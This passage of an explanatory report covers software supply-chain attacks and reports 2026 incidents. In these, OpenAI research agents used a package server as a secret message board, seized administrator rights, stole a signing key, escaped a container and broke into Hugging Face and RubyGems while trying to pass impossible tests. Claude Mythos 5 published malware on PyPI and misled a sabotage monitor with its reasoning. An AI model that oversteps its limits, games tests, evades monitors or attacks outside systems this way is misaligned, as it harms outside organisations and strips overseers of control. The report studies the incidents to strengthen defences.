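| Ethersphere's Swarm Desktop app, 9 November | GitHub and the app's updater | About 8½ hours |

For popular packages with recognisable malware, exposure now seems to normally last hours. This can't be compared directly with the earlier figure of 209 days, because Ohm's sample included obscure packages that hardly anyone installed, while the table lists only attacks caught quickly enough to make the news. Neither includes bad releases that are still unnoticed.

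Hours can still be enough time for a bad version to spread. Swarm Desktop's updater could offer it to many of the app's users within about ten minutes. Only about 65 people or scanners had downloaded it by the morning, mainly because the app has few users.

### When does a worm die out?

Epidemiologists describe an infection by its reproduction number, R, and the same idea works for these worms. Here R is the mean number of further publishers captured by each captured publisher. Starting from one publisher, round *k* captures R^k more on average, and the total after *n* rounds is

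1 + R + R² + … + R^n

| Round | New publishers if R = 0.8 | New publishers if R = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 27 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 81 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 243 |
| Total | 3.7 | 364 |

With R at 0.8, the total never exceeds five, however long the worm runs, but with R at 3 it passes 300 in five rounds. If a round took an hour, the second worm would have completed four rounds before npm removed the last bad TanStack file.

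Growth eventually slows because the worm runs out of new publishers. R is also an average across publishers that differ widely. Most have few users and would not pass the worm on, but capturing one like keyv's could let it capture hundreds of others. A worm with R below 1 can therefore still cause a large outbreak if it reaches a widely used package early.

Nobody has published a reliable R for any of these waves, and package counts are a poor substitute because one publisher can own many packages. Of the 169 packages in the May count, 42 belonged to TanStack and 65 to the software company UiPath, so two publishers would account for nearly two-thirds of the total.

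It helps to split R into two factors:

R = m × s

Here *m* is the mean number of other publishers who install a captured publisher's bad releases, and *s* is the share of those publishers whose publishing rights the worm can steal and use. If 30 publishers install the releases and the worm can use the rights of one in ten, R is 3. If publishers install the releases at a steady rate and the registry removes them in a quarter of the time, *m* falls to 7.5 and R to 0.75. Faster detection and removal can therefore stop an outbreak even if they don't prevent the first break-in.

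Disabling installation scripts effectively lowers *m*, because the worm no longer runs when somebody installs the package, though it may still run when somebody uses it. Requiring a person to confirm each release lowers *s*. So does limiting each token to one package instead of all the packages a developer maintains, because the worm then has fewer places to copy itself.

### Credentials that last only minutes

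After the September 2025 wave, GitHub announced shorter lifetimes for npm tokens and encouraged trusted publishing. In December it cancelled npm's old long-lived tokens. If the only valid credential exists briefly on a release server, a worm on a developer's laptop can't steal it to publish packages. LiteLLM's forgotten key would also have been useless in October if it had expired after a week.

This defence did not stop the TanStack and ChainDrop attacks, in which the bad releases went out through trusted publishing. The credential lasts only minutes, but malware already running where it appears can use it within seconds. TanStack also points out that once a project has set up trusted publishing, nobody reviews the individual releases. Trusted publishing lowers *s* for laptops but does much less for release servers, which often hold the rights to the most popular packages.

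TanStack has considered going back to short-lived tokens with a manual review, or checking that each release came from the expected step of the job. The second option would have caught its attacker, who published without the official publishing step running. A manual review would have given someone the chance to ask why there was a release after the tests had failed. LiteLLM's approval device in the office served a similar purpose until the company made it optional. Such a device would also be an obstacle to an AI system that had every password but could not press a button.

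### Waiting before installing

Another defence is for downstream machines to refuse new versions until they reach a minimum age. A one-day minimum would have kept every npm and PyPI release in the table off machines that enforced it. It would not have helped users of the Swarm Desktop app, which had its own updater.

If a share *w* of publishers wait to install new releases until the registry has had time to remove bad ones, R falls to R × (1 − w). A worm with an R of 3 would die out if more than two-thirds of publishers waited. The installer controls this delay, unlike the pause in a staged rollout, which the release's publisher controls.

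A voluntary rule leaves gaps. OpenAI was already introducing a minimum age for package releases when the TanStack packages appeared, but the two computers that the malware infected had not yet received the setting. A company can make the rule compulsory on its own machines. A registry could impose it on everyone by delaying new releases, but whoever controlled the registry could lift the delay.

Security companies could still find malware if everybody waited to install new releases, because they would have good reason to keep examining those releases immediately. In the TanStack and LiteLLM cases, outside researchers reported the malware within half an hour. But these checks only catch malware that researchers can recognise without running it for long. A one-day wait would not have protected users from the SolarWinds and XZ Utils backdoors, which stayed hidden for a month or more.

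The more serious objection is that waiting also delays repairs. On 21 October 2026, the day of the bad LiteLLM release, the developers of PHP, a language which an estimated 70 per cent of websites use, shipped emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) that researchers had found the flaws with help from AI models. According to TechTarget, word had leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, though SC Media UK knew of no mass exploitation. A website with a strict seven-day wait could not have installed the fixes until 28 October.

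PHP does not come through npm, so an npm setting would not have delayed it. But an organisation that applied one rule to all its software on 21 October would have wanted to refuse LiteLLM's new release and install PHP's immediately. A one-day wait would have worked reasonably well, blocking LiteLLM's release and delaying PHP's fixes only until 22 October. An exception for urgent fixes would do better, as long as the publisher does not decide what counts as urgent, because an attacker with publishing rights also writes the release notes and can call any release an emergency fix.

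Someone outside the pipeline, such as a national security agency or the organisation's own staff, should therefore make the decision after checking the flaw and the fix through a separate channel. This would have been easy for PHP, because so many people were discussing it online. If an obscure package had a real flaw, perhaps nobody would do the check, and users would have to wait out the day.

### Authority, permissions, time and recovery

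The Shai-Hulud worms first gained one publisher's right to release packages, usually through a stolen token. They then spread using each new victim's existing permissions, mostly without changing them. The TanStack attacker altered the shared cache about eight and a half hours before an outside researcher alerted the maintainers. Registries removed the bad versions, but owners had to replace the stolen credentials themselves.

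LiteLLM's attacker started with a master key that the company had exposed and not revoked, and gained an owner's rights on GitHub. The attacker then disabled protections on the release process and changed where it got its source code. No one noticed until Upwind's researcher reported the release, nearly eleven days after the first unauthorised change. LiteLLM recovered by removing almost everyone's access, revoking its tokens and restoring access gradually.

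The attackers gained the right to publish Microsoft's Agent Framework by an unknown route, and no report of the attack mentions changed permissions. Security companies reported the bad versions, PyPI blocked them, and anyone who had installed one had to clean the machine before replacing its credentials. Because the route is unknown, outsiders cannot tell how long the attackers had held the right to publish.

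## OpenAI, 2026: agents with administrator rights on a package server

AI agents at OpenAI broke into a package server in the summer of 2026, although nobody had told them to. The npm worms, in contrast, stole what people had written them to steal. The agents gained administrator rights in June and lost them in July, when staff rebuilt the server. Within two days, agents were misusing the new one. Some went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

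OpenAI's own technical report is the fullest account. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provides a partial check on it. METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out that investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### One server for thousands of isolated agents

OpenAI trains and tests agents by giving each one a task and a container, an isolated working environment with its own files and tools. It intended the agents in this incident to have no contact with one another, and many of them to have no internet access. But programming tasks often need packages that are not in the container. OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog, instead of letting containers connect directly to npm or PyPI. Artifactory fetched packages from outside, cached them and passed them on.

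This reduced direct contact with the internet and made installation more reliable. OpenAI gave many of its workloads (the individual training and test jobs) the same Artifactory credential so that agents could download packages, presumably because managing one credential is easier than issuing thousands.

The containers were therefore less isolated than they appeared, because each could reach the server and the server could reach the internet. As METR understands it, Artifactory isn't designed to hide one user's activity from another, so agents could see what others had fetched. The shared credential also let them leave files on the server.

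Running many agents also made it more likely that at least one would find a flaw in the server. If each had a one in 10,000 chance, a single agent would almost certainly fail, but by the formula used earlier for staged rollouts, there would be an 86 per cent chance that at least one of 20,000 agents succeeded. The one in 10,000 figure is invented, but METR reports that OpenAI did launch tens of thousands of agents on a single test in July. Copies of one model tend to try the same things, so the real chance would be lower. But once the agents could leave each other messages, they could all use what one of them had discovered.

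### From a note to administrator rights

Agents wrote their first known file to the server on 20 April. On 8 May, OpenAI accidentally gave an agent an impossible task, a spreadsheet that depended on Google Drive documents the agent could not open. The agent tried to reach them through Artifactory, failed, and left a file behind. Four days later, another agent, which was missing a file about proteins, wrote a note on the server asking others to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own, using the server as a message board. By 26 May, agents were using a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

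On 26 June, agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. They used another flaw in Artifactory to turn the shared credential into an administrator's. Within 22 minutes they had created two administrator accounts that did not depend on the shared credential. They also installed plugins, small programs that extend the server, and could then run commands on it.

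On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged scanning of the research network. Staff on call traced the scan to the ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into the network. They advised that the run could continue.

The agents' traffic grew until it overloaded the server late on 4 July. While restoring the server the next day, staff found an unauthorised account, the plugins and changed settings. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A side effect had revealed the intrusion, as the half-second delay did with XZ Utils, and agents that generated less traffic might have kept their rights for longer.

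### Why the first repair failed

OpenAI brought a rebuilt server online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. Its cache was empty, so the old messages were gone. Staff removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the route to administrator rights and restricted the requests that agents could make. They also reported the flaw to JFrog. Tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about 47 hours after the new server came online, agents reached an outside website through it.

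The repair had closed the route that the agents used in June, but their containers could still reach the same product, which had other unknown flaws. The agents also did not need the old credential to communicate, because the new message board used a part of the server that required no login, as the programmer Willison (2026) explains in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, a summary of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat conference. In a separate post, Willison (2026) notes that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with reporting eight vulnerabilities.

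Rebuilding the server and deleting the messages also left the models unchanged. Most of the agents ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained while the first message board and the internet route existed. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for communicating through improvised channels and for probing systems outside their task. Such probing became more common during one training run that contributed to the research model.

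The agents also returned to tasks that no model had ever solved. ExploitGym has 198 of these among its 898 tasks, probably because some are impossible. They made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to probe its surroundings and join the discussion.

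Leaders of the incident response either did not know about the message board or did not grasp its importance, although on-call staff had found it more than a week earlier. The on-call staff had fixed a flaw in a server without realizing that the agents were cooperating to find flaws.

### Did agents alter what other machines installed?

After 8 July, agents tried to regain administrator rights and at first failed. On 13 July they ran code on the server and copied the key that signs its login tokens. They could then create their own administrator tokens, as the SolarWinds intruders had done with stolen keys. The key did not sign packages, so agents could not use it to forge a software publisher's signature.

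An administrator of a package server can change what it stores. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had already changed one item without administrator rights. From 9 July they worked on replacing a container image in Artifactory's cache. The server stored their version under a trusted image's name and could have delivered it to any workload that requested the trusted image. OpenAI confirmed the replacement but found no evidence that any workload had downloaded or run the agents' version.

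The report describes no other case of an altered package reaching another workload. On 13 July, agents made the server fetch a malicious package, but that package targeted the server itself. METR found that agents had also put modified test programs in the cache and tried to get the server to deliver them, but METR did not see them succeed.

The agents could have used their administrator rights to replace a commonly used package. Every workload that installed it would then have run their code, unless the workload checked the file against a checksum from another source. METR thinks those rights would have made it straightforward to swap the test programs, but is unsure whether the agents used the rights at all. A replaced package would have reached only OpenAI's research workloads, whereas the package that Claude Mythos 5 published during an Anthropic evaluation went to PyPI, where anyone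 could install it. OpenAI reports no effect on its products or customer data.

### From the server to an OpenAI cluster

On 19 July, agents running a different research model found the stolen key in a part of the cache that needed no login to read. Earlier agents had left it there, along with code for using it. The new agents used the key to make an administrator token, which put the server under agents' control again without the agents that stole the key having to be running.

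The server ran on a cluster, a group of machines under one control system. Agents used a publicly known flaw in Linux to escape the server's container and take over the machine it ran on. According to Willison's summary, some of the cluster's service accounts had more permissions than they needed. Agents obtained credentials for such accounts and became administrators of the cluster.

A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC about unusual requests from accounts connected with Artifactory, but much of the damage came later. At 14:43, agents took credentials that let them read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to the monitoring tool. They controlled the machine the server ran on by 15:59 and created a new administrator account at 16:48. Staff began stopping the test at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

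In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages. Deleting accounts was not enough, because anyone with the key could make new administrator tokens for as long as the server accepted it. Update systems face the same problem when someone steals a signing key, and The Update Framework includes a way to replace keys. OpenAI went further and began rebuilding the whole cluster, including its database and storage. It also removed Artifactory from the research environment, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the activity.

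### The break-in at Hugging Face

Agents had guessed that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tests. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working user credentials in a public dataset there and posted them on the message board. The next morning, an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers reveal their own credentials, and hundreds of agents joined the effort. By that afternoon, they could run commands on the servers. In under 13 hours, they expanded their access from one server process to administrator rights across several clusters.

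The IT company noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* traces the largest jump to an ordinary set-up error. The error had given full administrator rights to the account of a connector that several clusters shared. That account let a small breach become a large one, as OpenAI's shared credential did.

The agents also came close to Hugging Face's update pipeline. They downloaded four private code repositories and gained permission to change source code. One agent submitted a draft change that started an automatic build, but the change never reached a release. Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits, and its published packages matched their expected checksums.

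Hugging Face uses a language model to sort security warnings, and it noticed the break-in because several warnings together pointed to one, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its other systems had also produced signals, but according to noze nobody had raised their priority or connected them during the attack. On 13 July the security team cut network access, and the last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* puts the time inside Hugging Face's systems at about two and a half days.

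By then the attack had weakened. METR found that a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, but could not determine why. If they had kept running, Hugging Face might have had to evict a much larger and better organised group.

Hugging Face then closed the flaws that the agents had used, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It also had to review more than 17,000 recorded actions to work out what the agents had touched, and it wanted to use AI models for this. The commercial models it tried first refused, because their safety filters could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what would normally take days. A recovery plan that relies on AI therefore needs a model that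 an outside provider cannot withhold.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again about Hugging Face credentials it had found while investigating the package server. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

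### When a warning counts as noticing

How long the agents went unnoticed depends on which change one starts from. The table counts until staff understood enough to act against it.

| What agents did | Start | First signal at OpenAI | Staff understood and acted | Time unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote files to the package server | 20 April | 26 May | 5 July | 76 days |
| Gained administrator rights | 26 June | 27 June | 5 July | 9 days |
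| Reached the internet through the rebuilt server | 8 July | 19 July | 19 July | 11½ days |
| Took the token-signing key | 13 July | 19 July | 19 July | 6 days |
| Entered Hugging Face's systems | 11 July | 16 July | 20 July | 9 days |

If noticing were dated from the first signal, the first figure would fall from 76 days to 36 and the second from nine days to about one. On 26 May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet against the rules. The on-call staff saw more on 27 June. Nobody took back control on either occasion, and the agents kept their rights.

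The decision of 27 June is easier to understand because agents in ExploitGym are meant to attack software, so a successful test produces much of the same activity as a break-in. Staff who expect hacking need another sign that it has gone too far, such as a new administrator account. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at a weekend, though OpenAI does not attribute any of the delay to this.

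OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI made this judgement after it knew how the incident had unfolded. An alert did reach the right people on 27 June.

### What the agents were trying to do

METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent ran the unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

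As far as the evidence shows, the agents were trying to pass the test. Many had impossible tasks and looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. They believed an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and hoped to learn how it worked from Hugging Face's data. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so much of this effort was pointless.

METR had AI agents classify the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new participants. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 more broadly in credentials or shared systems, while 21 wanted to help other agents. The categories overlap, and METR did not have time to check them carefully.

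Neither METR nor OpenAI reports that the agents planned to keep control after the tests. The agents wrote openly about cheating and falsifying records, so they probably would have written about such a plan too. But wanting to pass a test was enough for them to create administrator accounts and store a stolen key where others could find it. Owners have to remove such access whatever the agents' motive.

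Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the others. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and thinks they carried the habit over to the message board. Cooperation may have weakened individual restraint. One agent recognised that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

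Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI for METR's inquiry. OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential details, though METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the report notes. Almost all the records dated from 7 July or later, so METR confirms little about the June takeover. It also confirms nothing about the cluster on 19 July, for which OpenAI is the main source.

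The roughly 1,300 transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so the researchers relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They say they cannot rule out that the model misled them. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests. The broad account of motives is probably right, because it fits both the messages and what the agents did, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

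### Stronger isolation and a central halt

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked all outbound network access from its research containers and required each workload to run in a stronger sandbox. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused some training for two weeks, removed other vulnerable shared services, and reduced standing privileges, the permissions that accounts hold even when they are not using them.

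Under a new rule in the same post, staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is a false alarm. This makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. OpenAI's monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors.

These measures soon failed. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September a research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in its internet address filtering, and that the kill switch failed. Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reports that in October the company ended internet access during the training of its most advanced models.

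OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company then had its strongest models attack the new offline environment. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. Looking for such flaws before agents in training find them is a better test than checking for the July flaws, but it cannot show that none remain.

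In November, OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from training to release, including a central halt system. The system stops a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, according to a Japanese news report on the post, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A job also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

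On 19 July, most of the delay came before anyone gave an order, so a faster halt would have helped only if staff had decided sooner. The automatic stop removes that delay when a model goes online, but an agent could take over an internal server without going online. Halting the agents also leaves their accounts and stolen keys in place, where later agents could find them. The halt system must also be out of the agents' reach, since in July they read credentials for the tool that was monitoring them.

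### Authority, permissions, time and recovery

The agents started with ordinary access to a package server through a credential that many workloads shared. They gained administrator rights, created accounts with those rights and later copied the key that signed the server's login tokens. On 19 July they also became administrators of an OpenAI cluster.

The first takeover went unnoticed for nine days, until OpenAI's staff investigated an outage. The agents began misusing the rebuilt server on 8 July, and OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert eleven and a half days later. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion into its own systems and ended it after about two and a half days.

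OpenAI first replaced the server, but agents could still reach the new one and exploit other flaws. OpenAI regained control after staff stopped the tests, removed the server from the research environment, began rebuilding the cluster and shut down the model. Hugging Face cut off access, rebuilt its machines and replaced its credentials. At both companies, people still controlled the underlying machines and could switch the agents off or shut them out.

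## Claude Mythos 5 on PyPI, 2026: an AI model publishes a malicious package

On 18 July 2026, the day before agents took over an OpenAI cluster, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI during a test of its hacking skills. PyPI blocked the package within an hour, and Anthropic found out six days later.

### An instruction to install a package that did not exist

The test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into a made-up company's computers to find hidden text called the flag. Irregular, an outside company that builds such tests, supplied the environment. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where it could search. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two companies had misunderstood each other,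 and the environment did have internet access. By its 30th action, the model had found credentials in the exercise that let it reach the real internet.

It also found the made-up company's instructions for new developers, which included installing a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. PyPI gives a name to whoever registers it first, so anyone who registered this one could choose what code those developers would run. The model planned to publish malware under the name and wait for the company's machines to install it. Anthropic is unsure whether the exercise's designers intended this solution, but considers it plausible. Real instructions can create the same vulnerability if someone mistypes a package's name or never publishes the package.

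### A new account instead of a stolen one

Anyone can publish on PyPI after opening an account, which requires an email address. The model tried many email providers, then looked for a phone number because it needed one to register an address. It could not find a free number, and it tried and failed to get money, including cryptocurrency, to pay for one. It eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. About 1,300 of the run's 1,881 actions came between the decision to publish and the first release.

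The SolarWinds intruders needed access to a company's build server, Jia Tan needed Lasse Collin's trust, and the npm worms needed other people's publishing tokens. Mythos 5 did not need anyone else's authority, because PyPI lets anyone register an unused name. But it gained much less control over software than they did, because its account could only publish under a new name and could not change packages that people already used.

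### Fifteen machines, all of them scanners

OSV's *MAL-2026-10779* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, identifies the package as mlflow-ui and lists three versions. The package posed as part of MLflow, a popular machine learning tool. Its code ran during installation and again whenever a program loaded it. The code sent the machine's environment variables (settings that often contain passwords and tokens) to the model and fetched more code to run.

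Fifteen machines outside the exercise ran the package. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that automatically install new packages to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its own credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's live database. Anthropic has not named the company. *Anthropic Incident* (Sharma, 2026), an article on StepSecurity's blog, reports that Anthropic confirmed in writing that it was not StepSecurity.

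The journalist Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14*, found 19 downloads that day through pip, Python's standard installer, compared with 778,243 for the real MLflow. Hakan estimates that the fake package would have stolen about 7,800 sets of credentials in a day if it had replaced 1 per cent of the real one's downloads. That share is probably far too high for such a new package, because each victim would have had to type the wrong name or follow a wrong instruction.

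### Minutes for the registry, six days for Anthropic

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Time since the package appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July, 11:27 UTC | The model created the package on PyPI | – |
| 18 July, by 11:46 UTC | PyPI put it in quarantine | Within 18 minutes |
| 23 July | Anthropic began reviewing old tests and stopped all its hacking tests | 5 days |
| 24 July | Anthropic found the episode | 6 days |
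| 27 July | Anthropic began telling the victims | 9 days |

The first two times come from PyPI's public log, which Hakan checked. Anthropic has given the length of the exposure as "roughly one hour", 90 minutes and, after a correction, less than an hour. The difference may arise because a quarantined package can't be installed, even before PyPI deletes it. Even if PyPI took a full hour, Anthropic took over 140 times as long.

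Anthropic credits PyPI's automatic systems with removing the package, while the Austrian newspaper Heute's *KI außer Kontrolle* (2026) credits a security expert in Vienna who spotted it and warned about it. Both accounts could be true if the expert's report triggered the quarantine.

PyPI only had to recognise malware, which it does every day. Anthropic had a record of everything the model did and wrote, but nobody was checking it. The company began its review only because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident on 21 July. It searched 141,006 test runs and also found break-ins by two other Claude models. The search missed some runs with internet access, including one from January that involved a fourth break-in, which Anthropic found in August. A much broader search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

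As with the npm worms, removing the package did not help the company whose credentials had already been stolen. When Anthropic published its account on 30 July, it had managed to reach two of the three organisations its models had broken into, and neither had noticed the break-in.

### From operational failure to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment. A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. Anthropic argued that the models could reasonably mistake real systems for simulated ones, because they had been told they were offline and such exercises often contain realistic details. It conceded that Mythos 5 had gone to lengths that fell short of ideal behaviour.

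In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation because it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It now concluded that the model had pursued the task recklessly and that its reasoning was biased, because it interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue.

The transcript supports the harsher reading. Soon after deciding to publish, the model wrote that doing so on the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. When scanners installed the package, the model took them for actors in the exercise. Anthropic later showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs one at a time, and they judged 79 per cent of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described only 1 per cent that way.

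Anthropic also ran resampling experiments, which replay a transcript up to a chosen point, change some of the evidence and let the model continue. In replays that resumed just before the model committed to uploading the package, stronger signs of a real internet raised the share in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. Even with those signs, it acted outside its sandbox in about 45 per cent of replays, much as before. Adding an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading by that route, but in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload instead.

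In another experiment, Anthropic reminded the model to leave alone any system the task had not named. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40 per cent if it had taken three turns since the reminder. Anthropic acknowledges a weakness in the replays, which is that they start partway through one bad run, so the model may partly be continuing that run's pattern. This possibility is also worrying, because an agent with a long task spends most of its time continuing what it has already begun.

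Anthropic found no single cause. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. It released the other version, which staff found more usable, and now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake.

The model's reasoning also misled an AI monitor that Anthropic uses to look for sabotage and recklessness. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions in this run, because it treated as true the model's explanation that everything was simulated. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed. A newer set of monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour when Anthropic tested them.

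### How often would it happen again?

One run cannot show how common such behaviour is, so Anthropic built a simulated version. An automated auditor gave models a capture-the-flag task that they could solve only by exceeding its stated limits. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system.

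| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action, out of 150 |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |

The three percentages come from tests in which the auditor was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour, so they don't measure how likely each model is to publish malware in ordinary use. Anthropic doesn't know how often real work combines an impossible task with unclear limits. The two newer models also took severe actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Because all the models faced the same auditor, the gap between Mythos 5 and its successors is better evidence than any one of the percentages.

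The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos 5 in an environment it had deliberately connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to accept malicious code. Strangers had put similar pressure on Collin before the XZ Utils backdoor. Because the institute's internet connection was deliberate, an accidental connection cannot be the whole explanation for what happened on PyPI.

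It is also unclear why the newer models do better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree on whether the reason is better training or the models' awareness of being tested. If it is awareness, the lower rates may not carry over to real work.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which made the model. The company has published the 1,022-page transcript, and in September it gave METR at least eight weeks to investigate, with access to staff and other records. METR does not appear to have published any findings on the incidents by early December. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August.

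### More than 2,000 uploads to RubyGems

Two months before the PyPI episode, AI agents flooded RubyGems, the package registry for the Ruby programming language, with uploads. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) dates the first upload to 5 May and counts more than 2,000 on 11 and 12 May. RubyGems closed new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 packages as malicious. The Hacker News (2026) reported at the time that nobody knew who was responsible.

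The purpose was also puzzling, because the packages collected documents that UK local councils had already made public. They did this through RubyDoc.info, a website that automatically builds documentation for Ruby packages. A package can specify scripts for the site to run during the build, and the agents used such scripts to fetch web pages. Willison (2026) noticed in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that one agent had labelled its own code a "malicious crawler".

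Kitts and colleagues attributed the uploads to OpenAI in September. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, which would be weak evidence alone, since anyone can choose a name. But agents that uploaded more packages in June had also looked for 49 of the same files as a group of OpenAI agents that had taken over a German wiki. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems. It said they did so to reach the internet for "benign tasks" and to retrieve public information, according to a statement quoted in *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* (Muncaster, 2026).

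The tasks may well have been benign, but Kitts and colleagues found that the agents had bypassed the registry's email confirmation to open many accounts, and had tried to steal users' API keys through a flaw that RubyGems did not yet know about. Those keys could have given the agents the same publishing rights that the npm worms steal. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the attempt succeeded. RubyGems fixed the flaw more than two months later, and people in its community told the researchers that OpenAI had never informed them of its role.

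### Open registries and automatic installation

In both cases, the first machines to run the agents' code were ones that process new packages automatically. Scanners do this to find malware, and RubyDoc.info does it to generate documentation. A new package with no users can therefore run code on other companies' computers within minutes. The minimum package age that protects ordinary users would not help here, because a scanner that waits a day can't warn anyone about a malicious package on the day it is published. The scanner's owner can instead run each package on a machine that holds no credentials, then wipe the machine.

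Registries could also make accounts harder to open. Mythos 5 needed more than a thousand actions to get past PyPI's block on many disposable email providers, but tedious work doesn't deter an AI model, and stricter checks would keep out volunteers. Companies can protect themselves more easily by registering every package name that their own instructions mention.

Neither case shows an AI system trying to keep control. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 worked alone, pursued only the flag and did not hide what it did. It was preparing another malicious package when the session ran out of time, but that package was for the same exercise. The RubyGems researchers could not establish motives because they had the packages but not the agents' reasoning. A short exercise also gives a model little power to keep, so it is a poor test of whether the model would try to keep it. The experiments are more informative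 about recovery. If a reminder of the rules loses most of its effect within a few turns, owners who want an agent out of their systems should revoke its access as well as tell it to stop.

### Authority, permissions, time and recovery

Mythos 5 first opened its own PyPI account. It then used a security company's stolen credentials to enter a database, but is not known to have changed anyone's permissions. PyPI stopped the malicious package within 18 minutes and removed it. Anthropic, the model's developer, took six days to notice, then halted its hacking tests and notified the victims.

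The agents on RubyGems also started with accounts they had opened themselves, and became able to run code on RubyDoc.info's servers. They tried to steal keys, but nobody has reported that they changed permissions. RubyGems noticed within a week of the first upload and stopped the flood of uploads by closing registration and deleting packages. It could not shut down the agents themselves, and they uploaded five more packages in late May and 83 in June.

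## AI agents in release pipelines: what they may already change

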